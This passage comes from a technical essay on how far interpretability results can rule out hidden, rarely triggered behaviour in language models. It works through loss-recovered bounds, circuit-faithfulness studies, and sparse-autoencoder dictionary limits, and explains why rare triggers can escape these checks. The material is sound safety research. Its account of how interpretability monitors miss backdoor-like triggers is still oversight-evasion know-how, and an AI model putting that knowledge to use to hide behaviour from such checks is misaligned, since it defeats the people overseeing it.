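In the inequality, p is the trigger's frequency in the evaluation distribution. If the trigger never appears there, p × c is zero, and even a residual of zero satisfies the inequality. An account that matches the model perfectly on every evaluated input therefore cannot rule out any behavior on that trigger.

*Practical Pitfalls* gives a small example in which a program answers a yes-or-no question about two numbers, both drawn from 1 to 9 in the test. A hypothesis that the program uses a different formula passes with zero loss, because the two formulas give the same answers throughout that range. A reader pointed out that they agree only when both numbers are positive or both are negative, so the test, which had no negative numbers, could not have revealed the difference. The post concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as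 the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

A trigger that occurs in the evaluation distribution may still be missing from the inputs researchers sample. The chance that n independent samples all miss a trigger of frequency p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3, so researchers need about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. For a trigger on one input in 200, that is about 600 samples.

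With fewer samples, the measured residual can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose researchers test an account on 10,000 independently chosen tokens and find that it recovers 99.9999% of the loss. They cannot use the table to exclude a 10-nat behavior on one token in a million, because their sample would almost certainly have missed such a token, and the behavior would then have had no effect on the score.

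Many circuit evaluations are much smaller than this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on test sets of 200 prompts for each variant of a task. By the same rule, a behavior must occur on about 1.5% of prompts to have a 95% chance of appearing in a set that size. The paper also estimates how much its scores vary between samples, which is good practice for comparing circuits but can't reveal a kind of prompt that no sample includes. The million pairs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* are enough to find much rarer failures, but the prompts all follow narrow task templates, so a trigger that doesn't fit a template couldn't appear.

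Checking the largest per-token divergences in a sample, as well as the average, can put a tighter limit on rare behavior. If none of n independently sampled tokens shows a divergence of 10 nats or more, researchers can be 95% confident that such tokens make up less than 3/n of the distribution. With ten million tokens, that limit is three in ten million. An average residual of 0.05 nats on the same tokens would show only that they make up at most one in 200. This limit is looser because Markov's inequality has to allow for a few huge divergences making up the entire residual, whereas inspecting the tokens shows whether they do. An account that recovers 99% of the loss would probably show many large divergences, and researchers would have to explain each of them before claiming the tighter limit.

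Unlike reading the model's outputs, this comparison flags every sampled input on which the model departs from the account, even when the output would look unremarkable to a human reader. But the sample must include the trigger, and the comparison needs as many samples as a behavioral test would.

### Checking every input

The bound succeeds for the addition network. Nanda and colleagues tested the network on all 8,900 or so pairs held out from training, so its mean loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ adds up to only about 0.002 nats across them.

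A single wrong answer would add far more loss than that. If the network prefers a wrong answer, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, for a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the other pairs could not offset this loss. The network must therefore answer every held-out pair correctly and give the right answer a probability of at least 99.7% each time.

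The total loss of the five-wave approximation over the held-out pairs was about 0.0004 nats, so by the same argument the account is also right on every pair. The network and its account therefore give the same answer on every held-out pair. If a hidden mechanism changed the network's answer on even one of them, either the network or the account would be wrong there, and whichever was wrong would have a total loss of at least 0.69 nats.

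The argument would have worked with somewhat higher losses, since any mean loss below about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ rules out even a single wrong answer. Meeting that threshold still requires recovering more than 99.998% of the loss relative to guessing evenly, which is demanding even for a task with a few thousand possible questions.

It also depends on testing every pair. If the network was wrong on exactly one of the 8,900 held-out pairs, the researchers would have had an 89% chance of missing the error by testing only 1,000 pairs chosen at random. The test loss also doesn't cover the training pairs, so a guarantee for the whole task would require adding up the losses on those too.

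This approach doesn't carry over to language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs and 125 trillion three-token inputs, and real inputs run to thousands of tokens. The addition network's total loss is close to zero because each question has one right answer, and the network gives that answer almost all of the probability. Ordinary text has no single right continuation, so a language model's total loss over a large test set is enormous even if the model has no hidden behavior.

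### Comparing the residual with a weaker model

Another way to judge a residual is to ask what else would have the same loss. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, argued for this approach in a written debate with Neel Nanda, who led the addition study, published by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) as *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*

Shlegeris objected that the percentage of loss recovered mostly reflects easy things, such as common words and basic grammar, which weak models also learn. He said that GPT-2 small recovers most of the gap in loss between mean ablation and GPT-4. An account of GPT-4 could therefore score well without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2.

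Greenblatt suggested judging an account by how much training computation a model would need to reach the same absolute loss. Loss falls more and more slowly as training computation increases, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. By his estimate, an account that explains less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured against a baseline that knows only the frequencies of single words or word pairs, does no better than GPT-3.5. He concluded that explaining the important parts of GPT-4 would "naively" take 99%. He called these numbers rough and said he still needed to check them.

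He worried that an account that explains 90% might cover only things that were never a safety concern. It might instead explain a good deal that is specific to GPT-4 and lose points on something trivial, but you couldn't tell which from the score alone.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's version, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting those activations to zero. GPT-4's loss after the replacement matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

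The 98.2% figure is close to Greenblatt's 98% partly by coincidence, because the baselines differ. Setting the activations to zero greatly increases the loss, which makes the denominator large and inflates the score. If the gap from a word-pair baseline were a third as large, the same autoencoder would score about 94.6%. The researchers prefer to report the equivalent computation for this reason. Even that figure doesn't measure understanding, since it counts everything the autoencoder reproduces, including features that nobody can interpret.

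Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. A version of GPT-4 with a damaged layer can have the same average loss as a smaller model trained from scratch but make quite different mistakes. Researchers can use the comparison with a weaker model to estimate how much could be missing, but they need other tests to find out what is missing.

### How precise an account needs to be

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 "a compelling point" but didn't accept that an account has to explain 99%. He thought most of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. He cited research that had found a similar pattern in much smaller models. He also expected 99% to be very hard to reach because networks would contain many interacting rules of thumb, which ablations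 would disturb in many small ways. Shlegeris wasn't persuaded by the point about ablations and asked why the lost performance shouldn't mean that the explanation was wrong.

If Nanda is right about where the difference lies, average loss is a poor guide to whether an account covers the crucial tokens. A residual of 0.1 nats per token could be 0.1 nats on every token or 10 nats on one token in a hundred. If the loss is concentrated, an account with a mediocre average could cover the crucial tokens, and one with an excellent average could miss them. Concentrated errors are also easier to find, because researchers can sort the tokens by the size of the gap and study the worst ones.

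There was less disagreement about ruling things out. One proposal, called enumerative safety, is to list all the features in a model and show that none is deceptive. Nanda was fairly pessimistic about it and thought it would require an explained share of something like 99.9%. Shlegeris had said earlier that explanations might need "many nines of reliability", but he doubted that enumerative safety has a single threshold. He expected the evidence for a model's safety to strengthen as the explained share grows. The inequality supports his doubt about a single threshold because the required share depends on p and c, and 99.9% is far too low for a 10-nat behavior on one token in a million. Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough.

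Researchers who commented on the dialogue disagreed about whether such figures are attainable. John Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard and said researchers should keep working on the remainder until they reach it. Rohin Shah replied that people had tried, but that with the methods of the time, a circuit had to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss, which defeats the purpose of finding a small one. Shah guessed that this was because the networks themselves are messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. Shah wasn't convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful, but he shared the pessimism about enumerative safety.

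Arthur Conmy, another commenter, objected that performance on all web text doesn't matter if researchers evaluate an account on a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed in principle. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an account that solves 40% must include something that GPT-3.5 lacks. He expected reaching such a score to be much harder than recovering the same share of the loss on web text. A narrow task raises p in the inequality by making the relevant inputs common, so a moderate score becomes informative. This helps with abilities that researchers can name and test, but they can't build a test set for a trigger they don't know about.

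In *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that we can interpret a network only at "a given scale of precision". At one extreme, a simple table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three explains almost all of the loss that separates an untrained network from an 80-billion-parameter language model, although such a table predicts text worse than GPT-1. At the other extreme, an exact account would have to explain every accident of training, including a great deal of memorized text. For example, a model might have memorized a passage of obscure fan fiction because a few dozen websites quote it. Remembering the passage lowers the loss slightly even on new text, since the same quotation may appear there, but Vaintrob thinks it unreasonable to demand an explanation of every such memory.

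Vaintrob proposes choosing the scale by comparing the network with a much stronger model. The difference between their losses shows how far the weaker model is from the best available predictions, and he suggests this gap as a natural level of precision for studying it. To see which mechanisms matter at a given precision, researchers would deliberately degrade the network by searching for nearby weights with a chosen, higher loss. This tends to erase mechanisms that take a lot of information to store and do little to lower the average loss, leaving the more general ones. Researchers could then rerun their experiments on the degraded network. He says it isn't obvious that loss is the best measure of precision, or that the gap to a stronger model is the right scale for separating general mechanisms from memorized ones.

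His proposal suits researchers who want to explain a model's general abilities, but it has a serious drawback for rare behavior. Like the memorized fan fiction, a response to an unusual trigger takes up some of the network's weights and does little or nothing to reduce the average loss, so the degradation procedure would probably erase it too.

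## What circuit studies leave out

A circuit can match the full model on average and still give different outputs on particular kinds of input. In one recent case, researchers traced these differences to a mechanism that the circuit left out.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's answers should account for its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by measuring the circuit's agreement with the model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For both the model and the circuit, they took the highest-scoring option from a fixed list as the answer to each prompt. When the model is wrong, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer.

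Their main test used indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues' name task, in GPT-2 small. The model chose the wrong one of the two people in the sentence on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers tested Wang and colleagues' hand-found circuit of 26 heads and three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections that barely affect the output, EAP-IG ranks connections by an estimate of their effect, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three are designed to find circuits that match the model's output probabilities, including on prompts where the model is wrong.

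The table shows results under mean ablation. Faithfulness here is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, scaled so that the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated network scores 0.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
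| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit avoids about 85% of the model's errors, and with only two names to choose from, it gives the right answer in those cases. Because it predicts better than the model on these inputs, they can offset losses elsewhere in an average.

The problem would not have shown up in overall agreement. A program that always gave the right name would reproduce none of GPT-2 small's errors, yet it would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, slightly more than the hand-found circuit, which agrees on about 98.8%.

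The choice of ablation changes the figures, but the gap remains. With resampling ablation, the manually found circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644.

### Close calls and rare examples

When a model makes an error, its top two options tend to have similar scores, so a small disturbance can change the answer. A circuit might miss errors for this reason alone. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correctly answered prompt that had a similar gap between the top two scores.

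The gap on the name task remained after this check. At matched margins, the hand-found circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the model's correct answers and 14.8% of its errors. But on some other tasks the gap shrank or reversed. One circuit in Llama-3.1 8B, tested on hard multiple-choice science questions, agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall. At matched margins it agreed with only 46.7% of them, compared with 54.9% of the model's errors. That circuit often disagreed with the model when the margin was small, whether the model was right or wrong. Gaps of 15 to 21 points remained in Gemma-2 2B on easier science questions.

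One task, filling in documentation for Python functions, was a clear exception. The small model tested on it was wrong on 35% of the prompts, and the EAP-IG circuit for that model reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. The circuit missed about a third of the model's answers, but it was no worse at reproducing errors than correct answers.

Automated methods might miss errors because they are given so few of them. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits for the name task were errors. But on the hard science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors, even though errors made up 38% of the examples used to find it. On the name task, Zhang and colleagues also tried giving errors half of the weight in ACDC's search. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement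 on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the natural error rate, the reweighted search would give a circuit that reproduces about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

### Restoring the missing mechanism

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit had left out. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each pairing one of the model's 144 attention heads with one of 25 kinds of position in the sentence, such as the position of the recipient's name. They used one group of prompts to search for a small set that reproduced more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers, and another group to choose the final set, which had 63 additions.

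On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit. Its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. It matched the model on 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. On a separate set of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point the researchers had allowed.

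Two controls suggest that the choice of heads to add back mattered. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%, far fewer than the chosen heads did. The researchers also kept the original circuit and added a constant to the wrong name's score, which makes errors more common without explaining them. With the constant set to give the same agreement on correct answers, this reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

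The researchers also traced how the additions worked. In the original account, some heads detect which name the sentence repeats, and S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads, the name movers, away from copying that name. Given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small answers Courtney instead of Sara, the right answer. The added heads bring in information about the object, here the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to Courtney.

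To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues fed only the changed signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original circuit's name movers. This produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. They also replaced the object information that the added heads pick up with information from a version of the sentence whose object was a snack. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. They did not find out which property of the object matters. A second, smaller route runs through five first-layer heads, which alter how the model represents the right name before later heads look it up. Substituting that representation alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

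The part of the residual that Zhang and colleagues explained was a mechanism, because it acts on many prompts in the same way and intervening on it changes the answers as predicted. Most of its effect passes through heads that Wang and colleagues had already described. They had found the heads that choose the name but missed some of what controls them.

This is evidence that a circuit with a high score can omit something real, but the errors differ from the rare behavior that worries safety researchers. They occur about once in 113 prompts. The search used 463 examples of the errors, and collecting that many examples of a behavior that occurs once in a million prompts would take about 463 million random prompts. There is also no sign that the errors serve a goal. They raise the model's loss and are probably side effects of computations that are useful elsewhere. The study does not show whether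 training would produce a mechanism that consistently pursues a goal on rare inputs, or whether the same search would find it.

### Failures on ordinary prompts

Zhang and colleagues could sort prompts into right and wrong because each had a known answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, an earlier paper from 2024, measures how far a circuit's output probabilities diverge from the model's, so its test needs no known answers.

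In the paper's comparison, the average divergence for the name circuit was 0.59 nats when the prompt that supplied the replacement activations had the same place and object as the original prompt, and 5.15 nats when the place and object could differ. By the original account, neither the place nor the object affects the choice of name, so the large increase suggests that the circuit omits something. The test itself could also cause some of the increase, because it makes the network process a mixture of two different sentences.

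The worst prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace. The paper hypothesizes that parts of the model outside the circuit are usually inactive but become active when romantic objects appear. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the choice of name, but they studied a different kind of failure. In the 2024 examples, the full model was right and the circuit was wrong.

The full distribution of divergences is much more informative than the average. With matched prompts, the average was 0.59 nats, but one pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34 nats, and the largest among a million pairs was 8.83. From the average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 11% of pairs have a divergence of 5.34 nats or more. For the greater-than circuit, which predicts a year later than one already given, the average was 0.08 nats and the largest divergence was 0.60.

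The paper also gives a formula for how many samples such a check requires. With 31,236 independent samples, researchers can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of the whole distribution lies below the samples' 99.95th percentile, but they have no bound on the worst 0.1%.

### Inputs unlike those used to build the account

An account can fail more broadly on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets with the matching type. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most, a common first step in interpretability work.

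A simplified version of the model, with four dimensions instead of 32, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplified version seems to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, which are enough for easy cases. The original uses finer distinctions to handle unfamiliar patterns.

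A simplified model can also make the original look better than it is. In another version, Friedman and colleagues made the attention head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone relying on it would therefore have expected fewer failures than the original had.

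A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one head had its largest effect when the model needed to repeat a word from earlier in the function. The simplified model matched the original model's prediction 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. However, there was no clear gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training.

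One explanation is that Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 familiar training examples to choose which directions to keep, so adding unfamiliar ones might reduce the gap. Another is that some features matter for unusual inputs but account for little of the variation in the activations. A feature can be weakly represented because it is rare in the training data, so simplification removes it early. This is a particular problem for anyone looking for rare behavior, but the evidence comes from small models in which the researchers simplified one component at a time.

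Some researchers compare the problem to one in research on the eye. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Later work with natural scenes found some cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Bars and grids could not have revealed this behavior.

Unusual inputs don't always involve a different mechanism, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for circuits in five language models that had to copy a sequence of tokens, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. But connections found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their method, the researchers trained small networks to use different components for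 two different rules, and it detected the difference. They did not test for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component, so they could have missed a finer specialization for rare tokens.

### Explaining one component on all text

Researchers can also try to explain everything a single component does, rather than a whole task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) does this for L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small. The head's effect on ordinary text helps explain why it lowers the correct name's score on the name task.

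Earlier parts of the model often predict that a word from the text will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they might predict "love". The attention head L10H7 looks back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its reduction in the model's loss. About 80% of the sample fitted this pattern.

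To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explained, they removed everything the head does except suppress words it was attending to. They kept that suppression only for words among the 5% in the text that the model most strongly predicted would come next. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, as a KL divergence, and compared this with the change from ablating the head's direct contribution to the output. By this measure, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect across ordinary web text.

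The remaining 23% depends partly on how strictly the researchers tested the account. A version with tighter limits on the information that could determine where the head attends recovered less. They also did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. On the 1% of predictions that changed most when they removed the head, the account explained 88.1% of the effect, so the unexplained share is larger where the head matters less. That is mildly reassuring, but the 88.1% is still an average over many different predictions.

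The same head, L10H7, shows why ablation can understate what a component does. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads made up some of the lost performance. L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less to suppress once the name movers were no longer copying the right name.

### The cost of a higher score

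Adding more of the network to a circuit should reduce the residual, but removing the last few points can take many more connections. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how many of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections a circuit for the name task needs at different levels of faithfulness. He compared models given further ordinary training with models given adversarial training, which teaches them to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs.

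| Faithfulness reached | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, second text collection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the first ordinary model, a circuit needed about 3% of the connections to score 85% and about half of them to score 95%. Going from 1,000 connections to 8,000 raised the score only from 87% to 91%. A circuit with half of the model's connections hardly simplifies it, and these results support Shah's point that a circuit must include much of the model to recover nearly all of its performance.

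These figures are rough. Elimadi, the preprint's only author, tested a fixed series of circuit sizes, each roughly double the last, so the first ordinary model reached 95% somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 connections. He used 200 prompts and one method of ranking connections, and a better method might find smaller circuits. The adversarially trained model shows that the number of connections needed depends on the network as well as the method. It still did the name task almost perfectly but scored only 0.442 on the greater-than task, compared with 0.671 for the first ordinary model.

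A circuit's apparent size also depends on what researchers count as part of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, rather than only those the search selected, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look small because unlisted connections contribute to its score.

A higher faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a better circuit either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated searches with 30 random starting points per task and compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts than another circuit the search had already found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the swings in single-prompt scores also appeared when the researchers searched for a separate circuit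 for each prompt.

Extra connections also do not necessarily help with the inputs that a smaller circuit gets wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the name task, the EAP-IG circuit had 6,498 connections and a faithfulness of 0.987, yet it failed to reproduce more than half of the model's errors. The hand-found circuit, which left all the MLPs running, reproduced three quarters of them after the researchers made only 63 additions, chosen using hundreds of known errors.

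## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave out

A circuit search starts from a chosen task, so it is unlikely to find a behavior nobody had in mind. Sparse autoencoders don't need a task. Researchers train one on a model's activations across a broad range of text, then look at the features it has learned. This method also leaves a remainder, which researchers can compute exactly for every token as a list of numbers.

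### Splitting an activation into features and an error

A language model's activation at one position in a text is a list of up to several thousand numbers. The method assumes that the model represents concepts as directions in the space of such lists, and that it fits in far more concepts than there are numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Only a few concepts are present at any one position, so it may be possible to work out which ones.

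Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their autoencoder has two layers. The first takes the activation x and computes a strength f for each feature, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The second multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant b:

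x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that this sum fails to reproduce. Training minimizes the squared length of e plus a penalty equal to λ times the total strength of the active features. The penalty keeps most features switched off.

The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be left in the error.

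To measure how much the error raises the loss, researchers replace x with x̂ and run the later layers on the result. Adding e back would restore the original activation and loss exactly, so the error accounts for the entire increase. In the formula for loss recovered, the account's loss is the loss with x̂, and the full model's loss is the loss with x̂ + e. The score covers only the layer where they made the replacement.

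### Transcoders and error nodes

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input as a sum of a few learned features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes this as a switch from modeling representation to modeling computation. This switch made circuits much easier to study, because researchers could treat one feature's effect on another as linear.

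Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced its output on a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the features active on that prompt and the possible next tokens. Each connection shows how much one node directly contributed to another. A transcoder's output never quite matches the real layer's output, so researchers add an error node for the difference at each layer and token position.

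With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the graph explains anything. How much the graph explains depends on how much of the output comes from features and how much from error nodes. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because researchers don't know which features produced it. A path traced backward from the output therefore stops when it reaches an error node.

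Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error of an autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using the features of the attention and MLP components that feed into that layer. This explained only 6% to 10% of the error.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so averaging over many prompts can't hide a rare behavior. If the prompt contains the behavior's trigger and the transcoders have no feature for the response, some of the response should pass through error nodes. But researchers need a prompt with the trigger to see this.

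### Why rare concepts fall into the error first

A feature has to pay for itself across the training data. Suppose that a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens and, when it does, adds its own direction to the activation with strength a. Suppose also that this direction is at right angles to everything else in the dictionary, as researchers call an autoencoder's set of features. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error on those tokens is higher by a². With a feature of strength f, the cost is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. The feature then saves (a − λ/2)² each time the concept appears, or, averaged over all tokens,

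p × (a − λ/2)²

If a is greater than λ/2, the saving is positive however rare the concept is, so an unlimited dictionary would have room for it. A real dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training tends to choose those that save most. If two concepts are equally strong, one that appears on one token in a thousand saves 10,000 times as much as one that appears on one token in ten million. To match that saving, the rarer concept's a − λ/2 would have to be 100 times larger.

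This calculation does not depend on how a concept affects the model's behavior. A signal that makes the model disobey its operators would have to meet the same criteria for a place in the dictionary as the name of a village.

The calculation also shows that even a concept with its own feature leaves some error, because the best strength f is below the true strength a. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and think it significantly harms their autoencoders. OpenAI's design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoids this cause of shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

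A common concept can also take up more than one feature. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary has one feature that responds to San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Some of the added features do represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

### The frequency a concept needs

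Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be to get its own feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), each named by a single unambiguous word. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt about it and used an AI model to describe the five most active features. A person then judged whether any description identified the concept. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

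In all four categories, larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that activated at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Many features never activated in that sample.

| Features in dictionary | Share that are dead | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
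|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | just under 1 token in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 80 times as many as the largest one here. Training it would also require far more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder must see each concept a certain number of times to learn it, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. OpenAI trained its 16-million-feature autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in which a once-in-a-billion concept would appear only about 40 times.

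A dictionary can lack features for facts the model can recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary, researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did.

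Several broader features can together identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to pick out New York City. Researchers can therefore use the threshold to judge when to expect a dedicated feature, but the reconstruction will still contain some information about rarer concepts.

For triggers, the more serious problem is that frequency is measured in the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text like the base model's training data and included none of the formatted user-assistant conversations on which Anthropic later fine-tuned the model. A trigger that occurs only in such conversations would have a frequency of zero, and a larger dictionary would not help. OpenAI trained its autoencoders on passages of only 64 tokens, so their training data contained no activations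 that depended on anything further back.

There is some evidence that features generalize beyond the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, but the features also responded to images. Some responded both to discussions of a concept and to examples of it, such as text about security vulnerabilities and code that contains one. The researchers therefore hope that training on abstract discussions of safety concerns would help catch concrete cases, though they call the evidence very preliminary. This is more plausible for behavior that resembles something people write about than for behavior triggered by an arbitrary phrase.

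### What is in the error

The error does not seem to shrink toward zero as dictionaries grow, as it would if it consisted only of rare concepts. OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula relating the error of autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations to the number of features and the number allowed to be active at once. The formula fit much better when it included a minimum error that does not depend on the number of features.

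With 128 features active at once, the formula gives a total error of about 23% of the variance in the activations for a 16-million-feature autoencoder, and a floor of about 18% that would remain even with an unlimited dictionary. The exact figures depend on extrapolating a fitted curve. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that an autoencoder can't capture with a few features.

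Engels and colleagues examined the error in three open models. They fitted a linear function to predict the error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. The prediction works if an autoencoder consistently fails to represent certain directions, because the error is then the part of the activation that lies along them. They call the part this function predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

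Linear error made up about half of the total error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. It was smaller in larger dictionaries, which fits the idea that it contains features not yet learned. Shrinkage couldn't account for all of it, since the predicted error pointed in a rather different direction from the activation. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the variance as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was about the same. This nonlinear error may be part of the floor that OpenAI found. Engels and colleagues also found that large autoencoders mostly have trouble with the same tokens as small ones.

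To see what was left to learn, they trained new autoencoders on the error of a first one, a dictionary of 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and each got its own autoencoder. The one for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for nonlinear error left 59%. Features from the linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable, as measured by how well an AI model could predict when a feature would be active from a description of it.

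The second autoencoders explained about 46% of the linear error and 41% of the nonlinear error, so both parts had structure that the first one had missed. The researchers conclude that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than linear error, but the difference is modest and comes from one layer of one model.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error also affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the part's size, perhaps slightly more for linear error. Researchers therefore can't dismiss nonlinear error as something the model ignores.

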